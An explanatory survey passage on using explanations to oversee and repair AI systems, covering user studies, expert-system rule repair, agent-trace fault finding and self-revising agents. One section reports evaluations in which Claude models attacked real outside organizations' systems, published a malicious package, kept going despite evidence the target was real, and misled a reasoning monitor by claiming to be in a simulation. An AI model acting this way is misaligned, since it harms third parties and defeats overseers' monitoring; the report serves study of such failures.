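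Neither study had a comparison group that worked without the procedure, so Khanna, Dodge and colleagues added one in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (2022). They recruited 65 people who had played strategy games but never taken a course in AI, and assigned 33 to the procedure. Everyone saw the same explanations of two decisions, which contained ten errors. The errors arose naturally in the program, but the researchers exaggerated some because people in pilot sessions rarely found them. Both groups predicted the program's next move and then described what it did. The group using the procedure also had to explain why the program did this and say what they would change. They could label the problems they found, and had to finish one row of the explanation before starting another.

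| Average per person | With the review | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten errors found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that were correct | 18% | 12% |

All three differences were statistically significant, and more people in the review group found each of the ten errors. The share of errors found was about three times as high in the review group. Khanna and colleagues describe people in this group as "almost six times" as likely to find any particular error, but that figure is an odds ratio. The review group also spent significantly more time on the task, so some of the benefit may have come from looking longer. Most reports in both groups were wrong, and the review group still missed more than three quarters of the errors.

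The researchers had told everyone that the program would lose. This may have led people in both groups to see mistakes in reasonable decisions, but it doesn't invalidate the comparison between the groups. All ten errors were false predictions about either the next state of the game or its final result. The experiment is therefore good evidence that structured questions help people find wrong information, but it didn't test whether they help with wrong rules or weights.

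### Whether overseers need the system's reasons

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that overseers who must judge a system's decision before it takes effect often need to know the system's reasons. By a reason they mean information that the system relied on as support for its output, whether or not the information was true. Something can help cause a decision without being a reason for it. In the driveway case, sunlight on the car helped cause the robot to stop, but the robot's reason was an apparent reversing light.

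In their main example, a hiring manager called Herbert uses software that recommends rejecting April, a Black woman. The argument has four premises:

1. When the stakes are high, it should be possible to hold someone responsible for a wrong decision.
2. If the decision is fully automated, there is often nobody who can properly be held responsible, so a person should make the final choice.
3. People are directly responsible only for what they are in a position to know they are doing.
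4. Without an explanation of the recommendation, the person making the choice often lacks that knowledge.

Baum and colleagues give two arguments for the first premise. People who may face blame have an incentive to decide carefully, and a victim of discrimination should be able to demand an apology or amends from somebody. A critic could reply that it would be enough for someone to give reasons and express regret. Baum and colleagues answer that April would also be entitled to feel resentment, which requires a person to blame, but they accept that the question is open to debate.

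The second premise may withstand the obvious objection that April could blame whoever built or bought the software. Many people contribute to such a system, and perhaps none of them could have foreseen this recommendation. If the developers made the least biased system possible, they may have done nothing wrong even though it sometimes discriminates.

The third premise is a standard condition in philosophy. Someone who flips a light switch and unforeseeably electrocutes a neighbour is responsible for flipping the switch but not for the electrocution. Similarly, if Herbert has good reason to trust accredited software, he knows that he is rejecting April but not that he is discriminating against her. An explanation could show him that the software relied on her race, or on her college and postcode, which might make him suspicious.

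The fourth premise matters most when Herbert and the software disagree. Suppose he ranks April among the top three candidates and the software does not. The software may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. If Herbert can't tell which, his choice between the two rankings is arbitrary. If he knows the software's reasons, he can check for wrong information by asking whether the pattern is real, and for a wrong rule by asking whether the pattern should count against her.

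Herbert could instead rely on whichever has been right more often, himself or the software. Baum and colleagues concede that this sometimes works, but the two records may be equally good, and it is hard to establish whether past hires were the best available. They also respond to the objection that disagreements are rare. They argue that a recommendation Herbert already agrees with does not improve his decision, so the software is useful mainly when it disagrees with him.

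Baum and colleagues conclude only that reasons are especially suitable explanations, because people already use them to settle disagreements. Other explanations could also work if the overseer interprets them properly. The second premise is hardest to apply to autonomous systems because nobody approves each action. They accept that full automation may be better under extreme time pressure, as in some driving. Otherwise a remote operator could be blamed for a decision without having had time to consider the reasons.

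The points about knowledge still apply after the event, when a developer decides whether to keep a rule. But to repair the detector, the developer also needs to know about causes that were not among the system's reasons for its decision, such as the sunlight.

### When bad information and a bad rule coincide

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained access to other organizations' systems during security tests. In each test, a model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. No prompt specified which systems the model was allowed to attack.

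Anthropic had disclosed three of the incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It judged them then to be closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly described the internet as a simulation. On that reading, the models had wrong information, and the natural repair is to disconnect the test from the internet. Anthropic's researchers then replayed the runs from selected points with altered evidence, and in September Anthropic concluded that it had put too much weight on what the models said they believed.

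In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. When the researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run on its own, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled only about 1% as real. Stronger evidence, introduced just before the model committed to its plan, raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays either way. It abandoned the original route in every replay only when a line of output explicitly identified the target as being on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of replays.

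Wrong information can't fully explain this model's behaviour, since better information mostly failed to stop it. It behaves like a robot that crosses every driveway unless somebody proves that the car will move. Its estimates also seem to have shifted to fit its actions. In one replay, it estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When the researchers asked why it was continuing, it lowered the estimate to 1–2% or less.

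Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognized that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Further evidence that the company was real made no difference, and the model kept interacting with the company's systems in about two thirds of replays. A notice that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and in nearly all of those replays the model only read data. An explicit note from the operator cut it to zero. The false belief was about permission, which the model questioned only 1.5% of the time in replays. Correcting that belief would have fixed this case, but making the model check for permission would also keep it safe in later cases.

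An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and then tried to abandon the task, but the command for abandoning it failed because of another misconfiguration. The model tried to give up seven more times and eventually broke into an unrelated organization's system. The failed command was an execution fault, which can be repaired by making the command work. But being unable to stop did not force the model to attack anyone, so its disposition to keep looking for a target also needs repair.

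Isolating the tests from the internet would probably have prevented all four incidents. Anthropic has strengthened its test environments, but it also wants its models to behave well when such protections fail. One method is to train them on tasks that are impossible for a legitimate reason and reward them only for accepting failure. Anthropic left early versions of these tasks out of the final training of Mythos 5, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and now considers the omission a mistake. A version trained with more such tasks averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better.

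The replays have limits. They started partway through each run, so the models may have continued in part because they could see their earlier actions. Language models graded most of the results, and Anthropic did not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning. Comparisons between replays are more reliable than the individual percentages, and they support the distinction between a model that needed to know its target was real and one that needed to know it had no permission.

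The models' own explanations could also have misled a reviewer. Anthropic tested a monitoring program that reads a model's reasoning along with its actions, and the program flagged only about 1% of what Mythos 5 did. It classified the activity as allowed because Mythos 5 had stated in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the program flagged about 50%.

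A separate incident suggests that repairing the test environment is not enough. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for its own test, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions there too.

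## How developers use explanations to change the rules

A developer who has decided that a rule is at fault still has to find out which rule it is and what should replace it. In the 1970s, Randall Davis wrote a program called TEIRESIAS to help medical experts do both without learning to program. Experts used it to correct and extend the rules of MYCIN, a program that used doctors' answers about a patient with an infection to identify the bacteria probably causing it and recommend antibiotics. MYCIN had hundreds of if-then rules, so a wrong answer could come from any of them or from a missing rule.

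### WHY and HOW

A doctor could interrupt MYCIN's questions by typing WHY or HOW. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) gives an example in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY, and MYCIN displays the rule it is trying to apply. It already has three laboratory findings about the bacterium, so if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, it can conclude with a certainty of 0.8 (1 is definite) that the bacterium belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae. The doctor types WHY again, and MYCIN answers that it needs the family to identify the species.

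HOW works in the other direction. When the doctor asks how MYCIN established one laboratory finding, it names the rule it used. For another, it replies that the doctor supplied the finding in answer to question 11.

MYCIN could explain its decisions because it recorded each goal it had pursued, the rules it had tried for that goal, whether each rule had succeeded and, if not, why. To repair the rules after MYCIN has missed a conclusion, an expert has to see which rules could have reached it and why they failed.

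### A repair session with TEIRESIAS

TEIRESIAS used a similar record to lead an expert to the fault. Davis (1979), in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, describes a session in which MYCIN has named *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* as likely causes of an infection. The expert objects that *Pseudomonas* should not be on the list and that two other bacteria, *Klebsiella pneumoniae* and a type of *Proteus*, should. The expert could track down the problem alone but asks TEIRESIAS to guide the search, which goes as follows:

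1. TEIRESIAS displays Rule 184, which led to *Pseudomonas*. The rule applies only if the bacterium's family is unknown. The expert answers that the rule is correct but should not have applied, because MYCIN should have worked out that the family was Enterobacteriaceae.
2. TEIRESIAS displays two rules that could have established the family and marks the condition that failed in each. The expert answers that both rules are correct and that neither should have applied to this patient. A rule must therefore be missing.
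3. TEIRESIAS asks for a rule that would establish the family in this case. The expert types one in English: if the infection is a primary bacteraemia (an infection of the blood) and the sample came from a normally sterile site, the family is Enterobacteriaceae, with a certainty of 0.8.
4. TEIRESIAS misreads the two conditions as four, and the expert corrects them.
5. TEIRESIAS compares the new rule with existing ones. Rules that mention the infection and the site usually also mention where the bacterium entered the body, so it suggests adding that the bacterium entered through the gut. The expert agrees.
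6. TEIRESIAS asks why the expert added the rule, stores the answer with the author's name and the date, and reruns the case.

With one new rule, MYCIN now names *E. coli*, *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*. The new rule corrected three errors, because Rule 184 no longer applies and another rule, which requires the organism's family, can now be used.

The example is convenient because Davis created the fault by deleting a rule. He acknowledges that adding one rule at a time works best when the rules are nearly complete. The condition about the gut may also be too narrow. TEIRESIAS selected it because this patient's infection came from the gut, which guaranteed that the rule would work in this case.

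More seriously, TEIRESIAS reran only the case that had exposed the fault, so it would have missed any wrong conclusions the new rule led to about other patients with blood infections. Davis considered only briefly how a new rule might affect the other rules.

### Rules without recorded reasons

Clancey (1981), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, reports that people who had not written MYCIN's rules found them difficult to modify. He found that the reasons behind the rules were missing when he tried to teach medical students from them. One rule, for example, is not to prescribe tetracycline to a child under eight, but it does not state that the drug accumulates in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. A doctor who knows this can break the rule when the infection might kill the child, but a developer who has only the rule cannot tell whether it needs such an exception.

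Some conditions in MYCIN's rules had nothing to do with medicine. A rule about alcoholic patients first checked that the patient was over 17, because its author assumed that children are not alcoholics. Someone who mistook the age limit for a medical fact might keep it when it should change, or copy it into rules where it does not belong. When Clancey's group rebuilt MYCIN as NEOMYCIN, they needed many hours with the original authors to work out the reasoning behind the rules.

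TEIRESIAS asked for a reason for the new rule, and in Davis's session the expert answered that MYCIN had failed to work out the bacterial family and had therefore misapplied Rule 184. This records why someone added the new rule, but not why a blood infection that began in the gut points to Enterobacteriaceae, which a later developer would need to know before changing the new rule.

The delivery robot's limit of 0.2 could cause the same problem. If its designers stored the limit without the costs of 100 for a collision and 20 for a wait, a developer who wanted to reduce delays could not tell whether 0.2 was a legal requirement, a measured error rate or a trade-off. Even with the costs, the developer would want to know who had decided that a collision was only five times as bad as a wait, and why.

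### The revision loop

A more complete procedure than Davis's has five stages:

1. Locate the rule that produced the decision, with the help of an explanation and the decision record.
2. Propose a change.
3. Replay the failed case to check that the decision changes.
4. Run regression tests, which check that the change has not broken cases that worked before.
5. Release the new version, preferably to a few machines at first, and keep the old one in case it has to come back.

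A developer has traced the robot's stop at the driveway to a detector that mistakes reflections for reversing lights. A reflection usually shifts across the bodywork as the robot moves, while a lamp stays in place, so the developer changes the detector to ignore any glow that shifts. In a replay of the recorded approach, the estimate falls from 0.26 to 0.06 and the robot crosses.

For the regression test, suppose the company has records of 40 stops for reflections and 60 for real reversing lights, and that a car with its reversing lights on moves 90% of the time. The new version crosses at 36 of the 40 reflections, saving 14 units each time, or 504 in total. But it also misses eight real lights. Crossing in front of a car with its reversing lights on has an expected harm of 90 units, compared with 20 for waiting, so each miss loses 70 units, and the eight lose 560. The change corrects the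 case that prompted it and most others like it, but makes the robot worse overall. If the developer can reduce the misses to one, the loss falls to 70 units and the change is worthwhile.

How each stage works depends on the kind of rule.

| Kind of rule | How to find and change it | What regression tests should look for |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule | Find the rules that applied or failed in the record, and edit a condition | Errors in other rules that use its conclusion |
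| Cost weight | Compare the totals for each option, and change a number | Unwanted changes in decisions near the old limit |
| Learned policy | Vary the inputs to find what the decision depends on, then retrain the policy or override it in some situations | Changes in situations that seem unrelated |
| Agent's prompt | Find the step where the run went wrong, and reword or add an instruction | Instructions that the model now neglects or applies too widely |

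Changes to cost weights are the easiest to check. If the records include the robot's estimates, a developer can calculate, without running the robot's software, which past decisions a new weight would have changed.

Changes to prompts are harder to test, because a language-model agent may act differently each time it runs. If an agent fails at a task 30% of the time, one successful run after a change to its prompt is weak evidence that the change helped, since the agent would have succeeded 70% of the time anyway. Ten successes in a row are much stronger evidence, because an unchanged agent would achieve that only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028).

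For all four kinds, replay is also limited to testing the first decision that changes. If the new version crosses where the old one stopped, the stored camera frames no longer show what the robot would see next. The developer needs a simulator or a real pavement to test later decisions.

### Explanatory debugging

Experiments with learned systems give some idea of how much explanations help people correct them. In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) studied a program that sorted messages about hockey and baseball, starting with only five examples of each. Seventy-seven people with little or no programming experience had 30 minutes to improve it. Thirty-seven of them could only label messages with the correct sport. The other 40 used a version called EluciDebug, which showed the words behind each prediction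 and let people add words, remove them or change their importance. On average, this group removed seven of the program's ten original words and added 34 or 35 others.

| Average result | Labelling only | EluciDebug |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the program, out of 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| Accuracy using a short list of words | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy using every word in the labelled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |

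The accuracy figures are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall when the program misses messages or makes false matches. With the short list, each action by an EluciDebug user raised the score about twice as much as an action by someone who could only label messages.

The EluciDebug group scored 52% higher for understanding, but this figure probably exaggerates what they had learned. The test used new messages about swimming and tennis, and only the EluciDebug group had a display of the important words. About three quarters of the gap came from questions about words with no obvious link to either sport, and such a display makes those questions much easier. The result is better evidence that people could read the explanation than that they understood the program. Most people in both groups also did not realize that the number of messages in each folder affected the predictions, although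 EluciDebug displayed this too.

EluciDebug gave people both explanations and a more direct way to make corrections, and either or both could have caused the gain in efficiency. Kulesza and colleagues designed the two to go together because they expected people to become frustrated if they could see a mistake but not correct it. They also recommend making every correction reversible and immediately showing its effects, even small ones.

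Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni reviewed 15 such studies in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, 13 of which involved sorting texts into categories. In one, online workers marked words that should not have influenced a classifier. The researchers removed those words from the training data and retrained the classifier, which performed better on new texts after each of three rounds. Ordinary readers, who can easily judge whether a word is relevant to hockey, would find it much harder to judge whether a robot should give more weight to a patch of light.

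### Repairing a Super Mario player

In *Interactive Explanations*, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021) trained a bot to play a clone of *Super Mario Bros.* and designed a new level in which it failed at three points. Thirteen students and staff members, none of them experts in reinforcement learning, tried to repair the bot.

A user pauses the game, goes back to the bot's mistake and asks, for example, why it didn't jump right. The answer describes what the bot predicted for each action and what would have had to be different for it to jump. The user then edits the explanation by choosing the features of the scene that should matter, a better action and a goal, such as killing an enemy. The program trains the bot for 5 to 30 seconds in a small practice area with those features, and rewards it only for reaching the goal. It then applies the new behaviour wherever the same features occur.

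Twelve of the 13 users (92%) repaired the bot well enough for it to finish the level, but only eight (62%) could make every change they wanted. With so few users, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to almost 100%. Users took an average of 25 minutes to fix the three faults. Most said it was very important to find the exact frame where the bad behaviour began. Nine used only "Why didn't?" questions.

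The diagnosis matters because changing a bot's rewards will not necessarily help if the bot doesn't recognize a danger. In one fault, the bot ran into enemies when there were coins above it, and its explanation was that running right was certain to be safe. That was wrong information, the first of the reviewer's five possible verdicts. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi also trained eight new bots with different rewards, each taking three to seven hours. Six of these bots overcame the other two faults, but none overcame this one.

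Users who could not make all their changes were limited by what the bot could represent. For instance, it tracked only the nearest enemy, so nobody could give it a rule about the second nearest. Likewise, the driveway repair's rule to ignore reflections is useless until the robot can tell reflections from lamps.

The study had no group that made repairs without explanations, so it can't show how much the explanations contributed. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi warn that patches with conflicting goals can produce unwanted behaviour in similar situations. They did not report whether the repaired bots could still finish the level they had trained on, an obvious regression test.

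### Turning a summary into a constraint

A developer can summarize a whole policy as rules and look for the bad ones, instead of correcting single decisions. In *Boolean Decision Rules for Reinforcement Learning Policy Summarisation*, McCarthy, Nair and colleagues (2022) summarized the policy of a program that crosses a small grid to reach a goal without stepping into lava. They recorded the program's moves over 1,500 attempts and fitted short rules that predict those moves. The program reached the goal in 97% of attempts.

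The program turned 99% of the time when there was lava ahead, as the corresponding rule predicts, but only 58% of the time when there was a wall ahead. The second figure may be low partly because of attempts in which the program got stuck, since each push against a wall would count as a separate disagreement with the rule. Either way, the summary shows developers a weakness that they couldn't see from the program's 97% success rate.

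McCarthy and colleagues suggest using such rules as constraints, during or after training, but they did not test this. A constraint that made the program turn whenever there was lava ahead would change only the 1% of its decisions in that situation that end the attempt. Other rules would make poor constraints. One predicts that the program will turn right when there is lava ahead and the squares to the left and ahead on the right are empty, but it turned left in 31% of these cases. Turning left may often be just as good, so enforcing the rule could make the program worse. A person therefore has to decide which rules to enforce.

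### Finding the step where an agent went wrong

Language-model agents leave long traces of messages and tool calls, and the mistake that ruins a task can come many steps before anyone notices a problem. Researchers have therefore built programs to find the decisive error. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines this error by a but-for test, as the earliest wrong step whose correction would have led to success.

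In one example, agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. At step 12, an agent retrieved a table that included the film *Demon Slayer*. At step 16, another agent left the film out when it compared the rankings, so at step 19 the system answered five instead of six. A developer who looked only at the final answer might try to correct the counting, and one who blamed the search might replace a tool that had worked.

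Deng and colleagues' program, DeFA, first maps which steps used information from earlier ones. It then marks steps that may have broken the task's requirements, identifies where each problem came from and what it affected, and uses a language model to predict which correction would have made the task succeed. DeFA bases this prediction on the trace, without running the corrected version.

A standard test, Who&When, contains 184 failed traces, each with the decisive step labelled. According to *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026), the language models originally tested on it found the exact step at most 14% of the time. The table shows results from October 2026, all with a newer model, GLM-5.2.

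| Method | Exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole trace once | 17.9% | 68.5% |
| Repeatedly halve the part to search | 31.5% | 60.9% |
| DeFA | 52.7% | 71.7% |

DeFA is much better at finding the exact step, but a single reading gets within three steps of it almost as often as DeFA does. Getting that close may be enough for a developer who will read the surrounding steps anyway, though it may not be in short traces. About two thirds of the traces average fewer than nine steps, so a range of three steps either way covers most of the trace.

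DeFA found the exact step in 80.3% of 300 text traces from a newer test, Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), the test's creators inserted errors into successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed, so they knew where each fault was. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that labels for natural failures are often ambiguous because identifying the decisive step can require expert knowledge. The higher score may therefore reflect cleaner labels as well as easier errors.

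To decide what to change, developers need to know the type of error as well as the step where it occurred, because a made-up fact needs a different remedy from a badly formed tool call. On Who&When Pro, DeFA identified the type correctly only 41% of the time at best, but its diagnoses still helped with repairs. When Deng and colleagues gave them to Trace2Skill, a program that turns lessons from past runs into reusable skills for an agent, accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with Trace2Skill alone. This is more direct evidence that the diagnoses are useful for repairs than a score for locating errors, because it measures whether the revised agent did better.

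### Waymo's cars at dark traffic lights

In one industrial case, Reuters' *Waymo to update software after San Francisco power outage snarls self-driving vehicles* (2025) reports that a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco on a Saturday in December 2025, and that Waymo's driverless cars stalled in some areas. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, found the scale of the disruption concerning (Fortune, 2025).

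In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation before they proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday, but so many cars asked for confirmation at once that the requests backed up, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited for replies. Waymo had introduced the requests as a precaution in its early deployment, and they had worked well in smaller outages.

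Such a system can fail suddenly. Suppose 20 remote workers each answer two requests a minute, or 40 in total. If 30 requests arrive each minute, cars rarely wait long. If 50 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by ten every minute, so after half an hour 300 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait seven and a half minutes.

A developer who replayed one car's record might find nothing wrong, because asking for confirmation at a junction where the traffic lights are out is reasonable if someone can answer quickly. The fault appears only when many cars follow the rule at the same time. The rule had not changed, but the fleet and the outage had become too large for it.

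Waymo announced a fleet-wide software update that would give its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they could cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out. It also said it would improve its emergency procedures. The update addresses the cause Waymo identified, but it may not be enough. A commentary published by Stanford CIS points out that some of the cars were blocking each other, and that such a jam may be difficult to clear if the system treats each car as independent.

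Waymo's post contains no test results for the update. A good test would simulate many cars in the same outage and count both the delays that the update removes and the mistakes that remote workers used to catch, since fewer requests give them fewer chances to correct a car. The wrong answer about the school bus in Austin a few weeks later shows that remote workers' checks are imperfect, but it does not show that they are worthless.

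### When developers trust an explanation too much

A plausible explanation can lead a developer to stop looking for the cause too early. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) warns that people may rely too heavily on tools for explaining opaque models if they mistake the results for the model's reasons. It recommends treating the results as causal explanations instead. Even with a structured procedure, most of the problems people reported to Khanna and colleagues were not real.

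The revision loop offers some protection, because a developer can treat an explanation as a suggestion and test it. Suppose an agent's trace has 52 steps and a developer can check any step by correcting it and rerunning the task. Checking steps in random order would take an average of 26.5 attempts. If a tool names the right step 53% of the time, the developer can check that one first and search the rest only if it is wrong. The average falls to

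1 + 0.47 × 26 ≈ 13 attempts.

The tool halves the work, but a developer who didn't check its answer would change the wrong step in 47% of cases. The saving would be smaller if the tool were less accurate on long traces than on short ones.

Testing a change does not always expose a false explanation. If a developer blamed the delivery robot's needless stops on the late hour and moved its deliveries to midday, most of the stops would end because the sun would be higher. The explanation would seem right, but the detector would still be faulty.

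### Whether testing is enough without explanations

Some people doubt that developers need explanations. They argue that if a new version of the robot passes thorough tests, the company can release it without knowing why it works. *Justifiability and AI* (2026) defends a related position, that people can trust a justifiable model even if nobody can explain it. Buijsman (2026) argues instead for requiring explainability, in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*.

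The results of Kulesza and colleagues partly support the sceptics. When the program could use every word, people who had only labelled messages produced the more accurate version. They could give it enough correct answers to learn from, so they did not need to know why it made mistakes.

But the people without explanations labelled almost four times as many messages, and with the same number of actions they never did better than the people who had explanations. Mistakes about hockey also do little harm, so the program can be left to make many of them. A company cannot let its robots have 182 collisions to collect examples, and it may have only one recording of a city-wide power cut.

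Tests also cover only the situations that somebody thought to include. The pneumonia model that Weld and Bansal describe scored very well on test data while underestimating the danger to patients with asthma. Inspecting the model's terms revealed the problem. Waymo's explanation of the backlog likewise suggests a test that an earlier developer might not have considered, in which hundreds of cars request help at once.

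A failed test does not show which rule to change, but an explanation reduces the number of changes worth trying. Without one, a developer could try many changes at random and keep whichever passes, and a system that revises itself could do this very quickly. The more changes they try against the same tests, the more likely it is that some change will pass by luck. Testing the chosen change on new cases can then show whether it works.

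## Systems that revise their own rules from explanations

A system can also revise its own rules. It explains why it failed, attributes the failure to one of its rules, changes that rule and tries again. In ordinary trial-and-error learning, by contrast, the system receives only a score after each attempt. The simulated car that Irfan and colleagues studied learned this way, from the points it won and lost.

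Suppose the delivery robot loses 20 units whenever it mistakes a reflection for a reversing light and waits. If it learns only from the score, it might start crossing in front of any car with a bright patch at the back, including cars whose reversing lights are on. If it can also work out that the patch was a reflection, it can correct the detector and stay cautious about real lights. But this works only if the explanation is right, and there may be no developer checking it.

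### Tracing a rule back to its reasons

Davis's TEIRESIAS relied on an expert to explain why a rule had failed. *Representation and Use of Explicit Justifications for Knowledge Base Refinement* (1985) describes a program that produces possible explanations itself. Smith, Mitchell and colleagues tried it on the Dipmeter Advisor, which infers the geology around a borehole from measurements of how steeply the rock layers tilt. One of the Advisor's rules labels a fault, a fracture along which rock has moved, as "late" if the data show a distorted stretch of less than 50 feet just above it.

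The researchers recorded where the 50 feet came from. A late fault occurs in rock that is already compacted, so only a thin region distorts. On the Gulf Coast, this region is normally less than 13 feet thick and tilts by less than 75 degrees, so the length of borehole that passes through it is at most

13 / cos 75° ≈ 50 feet.

The full justification for this one rule contains about 65 beliefs, which the program classifies as definitions, theory, statistics or default assumptions. Suppose a geologist tells the program that it should have labelled a fault as late. A component called the Critic then looks for the cause:

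1. It finds the rule that could have drawn this conclusion and the condition that failed. Here the distorted stretch was longer than 50 feet.
2. It works backwards through the justification and keeps only the beliefs that could have made the limit too low.
3. It rules out definitions, and considers errors in the theory only if nothing else explains the failure.
4. Two suspects remain: the region may be thicker than 13 feet, or it may tilt by more than 75 degrees. The Critic looks for other data about this fault to decide between them.

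Even then, the rule may not need changing. If this fault was exceptionally steep, Smith and colleagues would leave the rule alone and update only the statistics. If many faults were steeper than 75 degrees, they would raise the limit by an amount calculated from the rule's justification. Allowing for faults of 80 degrees would raise it from 50 feet to about 75.

Records like this would have helped the people who struggled to modify MYCIN's rules without knowing the reasons for them. But the researchers wrote this justification by hand, and they acknowledge that doing so for every rule could seriously burden experts. Smith and colleagues illustrated the method with one rule and did not measure how often it finds the real fault.

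### Meta-AQUA: deciding what to learn

*Introspective multistrategy learning* (Cox and Ram, 1999) describes Meta-AQUA, a program that read simple computer-generated stories and tried to explain the events in them. When an explanation failed, the program examined a record of its own reasoning to find the cause. It then set itself learning goals and planned a sequence of learning methods to reach them. The order matters because a method that deletes weak memories, if run first, destroys memories that another method could have saved by strengthening them.

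Meta-AQUA started with the rule that dogs bark only at living things. In one story a police dog barked at a vase, and the program learned that dogs also bark when they detect contraband in a container. In a later story, a dog barked at a rug that had marijuana under it. A rug is not a container, so the program failed to find the explanation it had already learned and tried to learn a new one. While storing the explanation that the story supplied, it found the earlier one in memory. It had already had the knowledge it needed but had filed it too narrowly, so it merged the two explanations and filed the result under hiding places.

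Cox and Ram compared the full program with a version that explained its failures but ran the learning methods in random order, and with a version that did not learn. Each program earned a point for asking a question about a story, another for answering it, and a third if the researcher judged the answer correct. The table gives the results for the sequence of 24 stories in which the learning methods interacted most, out of six sequences in the study.

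| | Planned learning | Random order | No learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 25 | 7 | 1 |
| Total points | 91 | 60 | 46 |
| Attempts to learn | 8 | 26 | 0 |

The full program performed best, with less than a third as many attempts to learn as the other learning version. Cox and Ram also found that learning in an arbitrary order can be worse than not learning. Both learning versions explained their failures, so the experiment shows the value of planning what to learn but does not isolate the value of the explanations.

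### Reflexion: notes for the next attempt

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to language models. After a failed attempt, a model reads the record of it and writes a note about what went wrong. The agent receives up to three of these notes when it tries again. In one simulated household task, an agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It took the mug from the desk where the lamp stood, then went to a different desk and tried to use the lamp there. Its note recorded where the lamp was, and the second attempt succeeded. Over repeated trials, the agent completed 130 of 134 household tasks.

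The researchers also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. They used 50 hard programming problems, for which the agent wrote its own tests.

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Single attempt | 60% |
| Tests without written explanations | 60% |
| Written explanations without tests | 52% |
| Both | 68% |

Explanations helped only when tests showed which programs had failed. Without tests, the agent could not tell whether a program was already correct, so it made harmful edits. Using explanations and tests together solved only four more problems, so chance may account for some of the gain.

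The agent's tests could also be wrong. On a set of Python problems, 16% of the programs that passed its tests were incorrect, and Reflexion scored 77%, below the 80% that GPT-4 achieved without it. On a simulated shopping website, the agent wrote unhelpful notes and showed no improvement after four trials, so the researchers stopped. GPT-4 is now a very old model, but later systems kept Reflexion's basic method of writing a diagnosis and then trying again.

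### GEPA: diagnosing traces and rewriting prompts

A Reflexion note is mainly useful for repeating the same task. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, wanted lessons that would also help with new tasks. Their method improves systems that call a language model in several places, each with its own prompt, and it changes only the prompts. It works as follows:

1. GEPA picks one version of the system from a pool, which at first contains only the original.
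2. It runs this version on a few training tasks and records the model's reasoning, tool calls and outputs. The scoring program can add comments, such as a compiler's error message.
3. It selects one of the prompts, taking them in turn. A language model reads the prompt, the traces, the scores and the comments, diagnoses which instructions led to success or failure, and rewrites the prompt.
4. It runs the new version on the same tasks. If the score improves, it adds the version to the pool and scores it on a larger validation set.
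5. To choose what to revise next, it considers versions that have the top score on at least one validation task, and drops any that another version beats overall without doing worse on any task. A version that leads on more tasks is more likely to be picked.
6. When it has used up its budget of runs, it returns the version with the best average.

One of the systems answers questions that require two searches. The original prompt for the second search only told the model to write a query from the question and a summary of the first results. GEPA's version tells it to look for what the first search missed. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the query should name the region. This rule came from particular failures but applies to many other questions.

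Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that adjusts a model's weights from scores alone. Both started from Qwen3 8B, a small model, and GRPO had 24,000 runs for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Original | GRPO | GEPA | Runs for GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
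| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private information) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

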